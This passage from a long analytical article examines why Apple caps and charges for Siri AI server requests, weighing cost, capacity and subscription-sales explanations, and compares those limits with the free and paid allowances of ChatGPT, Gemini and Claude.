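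If Apple reaches an agreement with the Commission, the German subscriber would gain Siri AI on the iPhone and perhaps another 20 tokens a day. The agreement wouldn't necessarily bring the paid increase, because Apple also withholds it in the UK, where iPhones already have Siri AI.

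## Why does Apple limit use and charge for more?

In the November wording that Velasco quoted, Apple says it limits use to "ensure a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone". The concern is server capacity, since everyone else may have to wait if a few people make thousands of requests. That doesn't explain why Apple lets people pay to exceed the limit. Velasco thought Apple wanted to cash in on its improved assistant.

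Apple likely has two other reasons. Every request to a server costs it money, and a low free limit encourages people to buy a larger iCloud+ plan. All three reasons can be true, and Apple's accounts and the design of the limits give some idea of how much each one matters.

### Why a server request costs Apple money

Each request to Private Cloud Compute costs Apple money because it occupies a processor that Apple has bought or rented. A request that an iPhone handles by itself costs Apple almost nothing once the model has been developed, because the phone's owner has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity.

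Apple also uses the lower cost of on-device AI to sell computers. *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026) transcribes Apple's July earnings call. On the call, finance chief Kevan Parekh said companies were choosing Macs for AI partly because running it on the device costs less, and Tim Cook called the ability to answer some requests on the device "sort of a competitive weapon".

Requests with several steps cost Apple more. The search for an open bookshop takes two calls, according to pdfu, and the second probably costs more than the first. Apple's servers don't keep requests, so the second call presumably has to repeat the question and add the list of shops.

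Apple's income from a device doesn't grow with use in the same way. When Apple sells an iPhone, it sets aside part of the price for bundled services such as Maps and iCloud, and records it as revenue gradually over the life of the phone. *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026) reports that Kevan Parekh said in November that Siri AI would join this bundle, and that its cloud costs would count as a cost of the Services business. So iPhone buyers have already paid something towards Siri AI, but the amount doesn't depend on how much they use it.

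Apple doesn't publish the cost of a Siri AI request. *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%* (Rijo, 2026) notes that neither executive on the November call disclosed what Siri AI's servers cost. The table below uses assumed costs to show what one device could cost Apple in a year if its owner used the whole free allowance every day. The limits in the table are unconfirmed figures for before and after the iOS 27.3 change.

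| Assumed cost per call | 320 calls a day | 20 calls a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $117 | $7 |
| 0.5 cents | $584 | $37 |
| 1 cent | $1,168 | $73 |

A low limit protects Apple from the few people whose use would cost more than they paid for their phones.

Average use may cost Apple little. John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, said in November that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, a figure that covers all of Siri, not only Siri AI. If one request in ten needed two server calls, Apple would pay about $180 million a year at 0.1 cents per call, or about $1.8 billion at 1 cent. Apple's Services business cost about $29 billion to run in fiscal 2026, which ended on 26 September, based on the revenue and margin in *What Does Apple Do?* (Sean, 2026), which come from Apple's filings. Even the higher estimate would add only about 6% to that cost.

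Apple also spends heavily on developing AI, but limiting requests does little to reduce that spending. Its research and development spending rose 32% to $45.8 billion in fiscal 2026, and it expects operating expenses to rise 11% to 13% in the December quarter, mainly because of AI research. Most of this spending presumably doesn't depend on how many questions people ask.

### What Apple pays Google

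On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next AI models would be based on "Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of Apple's annual report, gives the reported price of the licence as $1 billion, apparently per year. Neither company names the other in its filings, so the figure isn't official.

Apple may be paying more than that. It added $13.5 billion of licensed assets to its balance sheet in fiscal 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that if Apple spreads this over four to five years, it comes to $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion a year, about three times the reported price. But Apple doesn't disclose what these licences are for, and the firm thinks some of them have nothing to do with Google.

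Even $3 billion would be a small expense for a company with $479 billion in annual revenue. If the fee is fixed, a daily limit doesn't reduce it. A limit would save money if Apple paid Google for each request or rented more of Google's servers as use grew. Apple hasn't disclosed which arrangement it has.

### Does Apple have enough servers?

Apple spent $9 billion, less than 2% of its revenue, on buildings and equipment in fiscal 2026, down from $12.7 billion the year before, even though it was preparing to launch Siri AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than five times as much in a single quarter, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). Sean calculated that Apple's spending slightly exceeded the depreciation of its existing property and equipment, and concluded that Apple was replacing what it owned.

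These figures leave out rented servers, because companies don't record payments for cloud services as capital spending. Asked in July whether Siri AI would force Apple to invest more in equipment, Cook said Apple used "some third-party cloud" as well as its own data centres. Apple's commitments to buy goods and services also rose from $13.3 billion to $24.8 billion over the fiscal year, but those commitments include films and other content, and Apple doesn't publish the share that goes to computing.

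Google is the obvious candidate for the rented servers because the January announcement mentioned its "cloud technology". But that phrase could refer to software as well as to data centres, and Apple doesn't name its cloud providers. According to Sean, Apple executives wouldn't say in November how Siri AI's work is divided among devices, Private Cloud Compute and other companies' servers.

In its latest annual report, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Apple added a warning that its AI business "depends on access to sufficient compute capacity" and that the market has seen "constrained supply, extended lead times, and increasing costs". Companies use this part of an annual report to list things that could go wrong, so the warning doesn't establish that Apple has run short of computing capacity. But it makes that more plausible, as does the worldwide shortage of memory chips, which AI servers need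 in large quantities.

Private Cloud Compute may make a shortage harder to fix, because its privacy protections presumably prevent Apple from sending a surge of requests to any available ordinary server. Apple assembles its own AI servers at a plant in Houston, but it can't add more immediately.

Over a longer period, though, capacity depends mostly on how much Apple is willing to spend. Apple returned $102 billion to shareholders in fiscal 2026, more than 11 times what it spent on buildings and equipment. If Siri AI is still short of servers in two or three years, it will most likely be because Apple decided more servers weren't worth the price.

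### What Apple could earn from higher limits

Services, the part of Apple that includes iCloud+ and the App Store, is its most profitable business. Apple (2026) reported that Services revenue reached an all-time high in the September quarter. *Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion* (Voorhees, 2026) gives the figure as $31.6 billion, or 27.6% of the company's total revenue. Services brought in a larger share of Apple's gross profit, about 44%, because Apple keeps 76 cents of each dollar of Services revenue after direct costs, compared with 37 cents for its products.

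Apple's Services revenue rose by almost 10% in the September quarter, which Snell called the lowest growth rate in three years, though exchange rates seem to have been a major reason. He described iCloud+ as gradually changing from a storage plan into a broader membership. It now includes Apple's television and games subscriptions in 100 countries, and he considered the higher AI limits part of the same effort to increase Services revenue.

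Cook made his July remark about "upgrade possibilities" on iCloud+ after Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs asked how use of Siri AI in the public beta was affecting Apple's thinking about computing costs and its ability to recover some of them through iCloud+. Cook said that it was early and that Apple didn't have "a complete plan for that". He expected some people to "want to use it a lot" and said they would be able to "buy up the stack", meaning move to a larger plan. He said Apple would then see how many did.

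Later in the call, Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked about Apple's investment in equipment. Cook again mentioned that heavy users could move to a larger iCloud plan, and said the balance between the costs and the income from larger plans was "a bit uncertain at the moment". Both times he presented the larger plans as a way to offset the cost of heavy users, but he was answering investors' questions about costs. His answers are also consistent with Apple mainly wanting to sell more subscriptions.

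MacRumors reports that Mark Gurman noted Apple's plan to charge for more use dated from June, when Apple had only just given developers the first beta. Unexpectedly high public use of Siri AI therefore can't have been the reason for the decision. Apple could still have used what it learned during the betas to set the size of the free allowance.

By November, Apple's description was more definite. Ternus said anyone who needed "greater capacity" would be able to buy it (Quintet, 2026, *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use*). He added that early iCloud plans had been "largely about storage" and that Apple had been adding other features since.

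Apple's services revenue was $123.3 billion in fiscal 2026, so a 1% increase would be about $1.2 billion a year. By a rough calculation, Apple could get this if about 51 million people moved from the 50 GB plan to the 200 GB plan, or if about 15 million moved from 200 GB to 2 TB. Apple has more than 2.5 billion active devices, so 51 million upgrades would be about one for every 50 devices. This seems achievable over a few years, but it would not change Apple's finances much.

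However, the upgrades would probably be very profitable, because many people would pay for storage they never fill and requests they never make. But a 2 TB subscriber who used every extra request would pay about 0.4 cents for each, so Apple would lose money on those requests if each one cost it more than that.

### Which reasons fit the design?

Apple gives each device its own allowance, which fits the cost explanation well. A person with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac gets three allowances and has paid Apple for three devices, and Apple now sets aside part of each price for Siri AI. If Apple mainly wanted to sell subscriptions, it would do better to give each person one allowance, because owners of several devices would run out sooner.

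Unlimited everyday requests also fit the cost explanation, since the phone can handle them at almost no cost to Apple. But they use no server capacity either, so they don't show whether the limits are due to cost or to scarce capacity. They are only weak evidence against the explanation that Apple wants to sell iCloud+ subscriptions, because people have set timers with Siri for years without paying and would be angry if Apple began to charge.

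Apple's warning that limits may vary with demand suggests a concern about capacity. Yet a daily quota is a clumsier way to manage capacity than refusing requests when servers are busy. A person who uses 20 tokens at 3 a.m., when the servers are probably quiet, can't make another advanced request the next time the servers are quiet. A daily quota is more useful for planning, because Apple can use it to calculate the largest number of calls it might have to handle.

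The rules for other companies' apps are better evidence of a capacity problem. Apple lets small developers use its server model for free but doesn't let large ones use it at any price, as Gruber complained. If cost were the only problem, Apple could charge large developers more than their requests cost, which would also bring in revenue from its best potential customers. Refusing their money makes sense if a few very popular apps could overwhelm the servers. Apple may also not want to become a cloud company that has to promise businesses a reliable service.

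Apple sells the higher limits together with storage, which best fits the explanation that it wants to sell iCloud+. It could recover its costs by selling small amounts of extra use without storage. However, using iCloud+ is also practical, because Apple already has a billing system and hundreds of millions of people understand storage plans. Giving existing subscribers the higher limits is generous for a company trying to earn as much as possible, though it may keep some of them from cancelling.

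The timing of the reported cut from 320 tokens to 20 also suggests a sales motive, because Apple is making it in the same release that introduces the paid increase. An allowance of 320 would have given almost nobody a reason to upgrade. But expected demand could also explain the timing. Apple added five languages in October and sells the most devices over the holidays, so it had reason to expect many more requests. Cutting the limit without offering a way to buy more would have been worse for heavy users.

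Apple probably limits use mainly because of cost, and it offers higher limits through a storage plan because it wants to sell iCloud+. Capacity may have influenced how low Apple set the limit, but so may sales, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

### What evidence would separate them?

| If this happens | It would mainly support |
|---|---|
| The allowance rises at quiet times or soon after Apple adds servers | Capacity |
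| Apple sells small top-ups without storage, at a price close to its costs | Cost |
| Apple keeps the free allowance the same for years while computing gets much cheaper | Sales |
| Apple gives devices a much larger allowance in countries where it sells no increase | Sales |

The most practical way to test whether Apple limits use to sell subscriptions is to compare British and American allowances. British subscribers can't buy more Siri AI, so a low limit there earns Apple nothing, but their requests should cost Apple about as much as American ones. The sales explanation becomes weaker if British devices end up with about the same allowance as American ones, and stronger if they keep a far larger one. The comparison will be fair only once Apple has finished introducing the new system, because devices in Britain may still be using the old limits.

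Judging the free allowance will take longer, but Apple's record with storage is not encouraging. A MacRumors commenter complained in June that free iCloud storage was still 5 GB after more than a decade, and believed Apple kept it that small to get people to enter a credit card number. Storage has become much cheaper in that time, so cost is a poor explanation for not raising the free amount.

Apple's accounts are less likely to settle the matter. The December quarter will be the first full one with Siri AI, and a fall in the Services margin could mean that the servers are expensive. But that margin also fell by 1.1 percentage points in the June quarter, before Siri AI was released, because Apple sold a different mix of services. One percentage point is worth about $316 million a quarter, so Siri AI could cost Apple more than $1 billion a year and the effect on the margin would still be within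 the usual variation.

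## How do the limits compare with those of other AI assistants?

If the leaked figure of 20 tokens a day is right, Apple's free allowance for plain conversation is much smaller than what ChatGPT and Claude offer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped limiting ordinary text messages in August 2026. The allowances are closer for tasks in which an assistant acts inside a phone's apps.

### The terms side by side

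The terms for ChatGPT and Gemini come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* and Google's *Get more out of Gemini*, as of the first week of December 2026. Those for Claude come from Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage*, as of November 2025. Zenken's March 2026 comparison, *ChatGPT Usage Limits*, gives the price of ChatGPT Go.

| Assistant | Free allowance | When it resets | Cheapest plan with more | Number published? | At the limit |
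|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI (iOS 27.3 beta) | "Generous"; 20 tokens a day per device, according to the leak | Around midnight | iCloud+ 200 GB, $2.99 a month | No | Advanced requests stop, everyday ones still work |
| ChatGPT | Unlimited everyday text; separate limits for images, files and data analysis | At a time shown to the user | Go, $8 a month | No, except that text is unlimited | The limited tool stops, text chat continues |
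| Gemini | "Standard limits" | Every 5 hours, up to a weekly limit | AI Plus, $4.99 a month | No | Wait or upgrade |
| Claude | A limit per session, which varies with demand | Every 5 hours | Pro | No | Wait or upgrade |

Google, much like Apple, now describes its plans as multiples of a "standard" limit without giving a number for that limit. In April, Google still published exact figures: AI Plus subscribers could send up to 30 prompts a day to its Pro model, and AI Pro subscribers up to 100. In May, it replaced these counts with limits based on computing effort. Google called the new system a "better way to allocate limits", but 9to5Google's *Gemini’s new usage limits are live, and users already seem frustrated* (2026) reported that existing users weren't happy about it.

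Apple's reset is the slowest for someone who runs out early in the day. A person who reaches the limit at noon waits about 12 hours for Siri AI but at most five for free Claude. SlashGear's *What Is The 5-Hour Limit On Claude's Free Plan* puts Claude's free allowance at up to 40 short messages per session, a figure that doesn't come from Anthropic. Someone who used Claude from 8 a.m. to 11 p.m. could have three sessions, or about 120 short messages, compared with about ten questions to Siri AI. Gemini resets every five hours but also has a weekly limit, and a person who reaches that may have to wait for days.

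### Three ways of limiting free users

Unlike Apple, OpenAI is loosening its limits. In March, according to Zenken, free ChatGPT users could send 10 messages every five hours. Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reported in August that the company was dropping text limits for free and Go accounts and moving them to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. OpenAI didn't explain how it could afford this, and Engadget guessed that it had found a cheaper way to run its models. ChatGPT may also show free users ads in some countries, which gives OpenAI another source of income.

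Google limits both how much people can use Gemini and the quality of the model they get. Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that from 9 October free users would get only Flash-Lite, a lighter model than the ones they had been using. AI Plus subscribers were due to lose the more capable Pro models at the same time, but Sharma (2026) gave the date as 13 November in *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change that will cost*. To keep those models, subscribers had to move from the $4.99 plan to the $19.99 one.

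Apple's table of plans lists more use of Siri AI for subscribers, but not a better version of it. Paying gives access to a larger model only in Shortcuts. A free iPhone user therefore seems to get about ten of Apple's best answers a day, while a free ChatGPT user can keep getting answers from a small model. Apple's approach could be better for someone who asks a few hard questions, provided its best answers are good enough.

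### Why the counts can't be compared directly

The companies measure usage differently. Apple appears to count calls to its servers. Google counts computing effort, which depends on the prompt's complexity, the features used and the length of the chat. Mehta adds that Gemini users can choose low, medium or high effort, and higher effort uses up the limit faster. Claude's limits are based on fragments of text, and OpenAI limits its voice mode by time. Since September, Go and Plus subscribers have been able to talk to ChatGPT for up to three hours a day, and those on the $100 plan for up to 15 hours.

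The word "token" makes the comparison more confusing, because 20 Claude tokens cover about 15 words, while 20 Apple tokens allow 20 calls of any length.

This difference favours Apple's users when they work with long texts. Ten separate questions about a 20,000-word report use ten tokens on Apple's system if each takes one call, the same as ten questions about a single paragraph. On Claude, the questions about the report would use far more of the allowance, because Anthropic takes into account the length of attached files and of the conversation so far. Follow-up questions late in a long chat also use more of Claude's allowance for this reason.

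Apple's method is less favourable for tasks with several steps. Asking Siri to text Mark the address of the party and the time to leave might use three tokens. With a chatbot that can't access the user's calendar or messages, the same job might take only one short question about travel time, because the user would have to find the address and send the text themselves.

A fairer comparison is with Gemini's "screen automation", in which the assistant operates apps for the user. In April, Google allowed 5 such requests a day for free, 12 with AI Plus and 20 with AI Pro. According to the leaked figures, a free Siri AI user can make about 6 to 10 a day, so Apple's free allowance is about as large as Google's was in April, or somewhat larger. Google has since stopped publishing these counts, so its current allowance may be different.

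Images are also easier to compare than conversations, because a simple picture is about the same from any assistant. Apple's leaked allowance is 10 images a day. Gemini's was 20 in April, and Zenken listed three for free ChatGPT in March. Apple's allowance falls between the other two, though those figures are or may be out of date.

### Google's plans are the closest parallel

Like Apple, Google sells AI and storage together and gives each plan a multiple of the free limit. Its prices are also close to Apple's. The table matches the two companies' plans by storage, using Google's plans page and the plan table for Google One, its storage subscription. Google describes the limits of its two largest plans as 5 and 20 times that of AI Pro, which is 4 times the free limit, so the table lists them as 20 and 80 times the free limit.

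| Storage | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | $2.99, up to 2 times | No increase |
| 400 GB | No such plan | $4.99, 2 times |
| 2 TB | $9.99, up to 5 times | $9.99 in January 2026, 2 times |
| 5 or 6 TB | 6 TB for $29.99, up to 10 times | 5 TB for $19.99, 4 times |
| 12 or 20 TB | 12 TB for $59.99, up to 20 times | 20 TB for $99.99, 20 times |
| 30 TB | No such plan | $199.99, 80 times |

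Apple's and Google's 2 TB plans are the closest match. Google's cost $9.99 in January, when existing subscribers automatically received the benefits of AI Plus (9to5Google, 2026). Google now sells it as a version of AI Plus, with the same AI benefits as the 400 GB version. It has the same price and storage as Apple's plan, but its usage limit is a smaller multiple of the free limit.

That doesn't mean Apple's subscribers can do more, because twice a large allowance can be more than five times a small one, and neither company publishes its free allowance. According to April's figures, AI Plus allowed 12 screen automation requests a day. Apple's 2 TB plan would allow a person with one device 33 requests at three tokens each, so Apple seems to allow more of this kind of task. There are no such figures for ordinary questions.

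The comparison also depends on family size. Apple's extra allowance is apparently shared by the whole family, so the 2 TB plan raises the total for a household with six devices by only about 1.7 times. In January, Google said AI Plus subscribers could share all the benefits with up to five family members, but according to its current help page, relatives get only "select" benefits. If those benefits include a doubled limit for each person, Google's plan could suit a large family better even though its multiple is lower.

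Apple charges less than Google for the first increase in limits. iCloud+ subscribers get a higher limit from $2.99 a month, while Google's 100 GB and 200 GB storage plans don't raise the Gemini limits. Google customers need AI Plus, which costs $4.99 a month but includes twice as much storage as Apple's $2.99 plan. Google cut the price of AI Plus from about $8 and doubled its storage from 200 GB on the day Apple introduced Siri AI, as Schenck (2026) noted in *Google's most affordable AI plan just got much more tempting*. The cut also made AI Plus cheaper than OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, as Barlow (2026) reported in *Gemini now costs less than ChatGPT Go*.

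Google also lets some Gemini users buy AI credits to extend their limits instead of moving to a larger plan, an option Apple doesn't offer. AI Plus subscribers can't buy credits, so a person presumably needs at least the $19.99 plan. That wouldn't help someone who runs out a few times a month and wants to spend a dollar or two.

Google's consumer AI plans all include storage too, so they won't suit people who dislike having to buy storage to get more AI. The larger plans add other products. AI Pro, for example, includes a subscription for smart-home devices and a version of YouTube with fewer ads.

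### Are Apple's models good enough to ration?

Viticci wasn't surprised that Apple was following the rest of the industry in limiting models that run on servers. But he found it "a little funny" to have to worry about limits for models that were "quite bad" compared with anything else at the frontier of AI. He also joked that people would one day beg John Ternus to reset their Siri AI limits, as they already do with Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI.

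Viticci supported his criticism with a link to a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Such rankings are good evidence about the models, but people who talk to Siri AI are using a whole assistant, not just a model. TechRadar's *Apple just confirmed Siri AI will have usage limits*, published on 3 November, was much more positive about the assistant. After trying it on several Apple devices, TechRadar called it "a remarkably good life assistant" but worried that a usage limit could make it much less useful.

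Both can be right, because a model can be far behind at advanced mathematics and still find an address in an invitation. But TechRadar's verdict is an impression, and the early reviewers of HomeView who saw Siri AI fail at basic tasks had a different one. The most useful test would give several assistants the same everyday jobs on a phone and count how many each finished correctly and how many attempts it needed.

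Mistakes also use up Siri AI's daily allowance. If Siri AI got one request in four wrong, a free user with 20 tokens would get seven or eight useful answers a day instead of ten. Free ChatGPT users who get a wrong answer can just ask again.

The best reply to Viticci is that Siri AI can use what is on the phone and act inside apps, and that its requests to Apple's servers are anonymous by design. A stronger model doesn't provide these things by itself. For the message to Mark, access to the invitation matters more than a stronger model. Someone who wants help with a medical letter may reasonably prefer a slightly worse answer from a system with stronger privacy protections.

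This reply is less convincing against Google than against a chatbot with no personal data. Gemini works inside Gmail and Google's other apps, so it may have just as much information about a person who keeps their mail and documents there. Apple's advantage is greater on the iPhone itself, where other companies' assistants don't have the same access to messages and apps. Apple's dispute with the European Commission also concerns this access.

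The daily limit matters most for tasks involving a user's own messages, notes and appointments, because other assistants can't easily help with those on an iPhone. For a general question, such as why the Roman Republic fell, someone who runs out of Siri AI requests can use free ChatGPT and ask as many follow-up questions as they like. Paying Apple $2.99 a month for another ten such questions would make little sense. A free user is therefore better off saving Siri AI for personal tasks and taking general questions to another assistant, unless privacy matters more to them than the limit.
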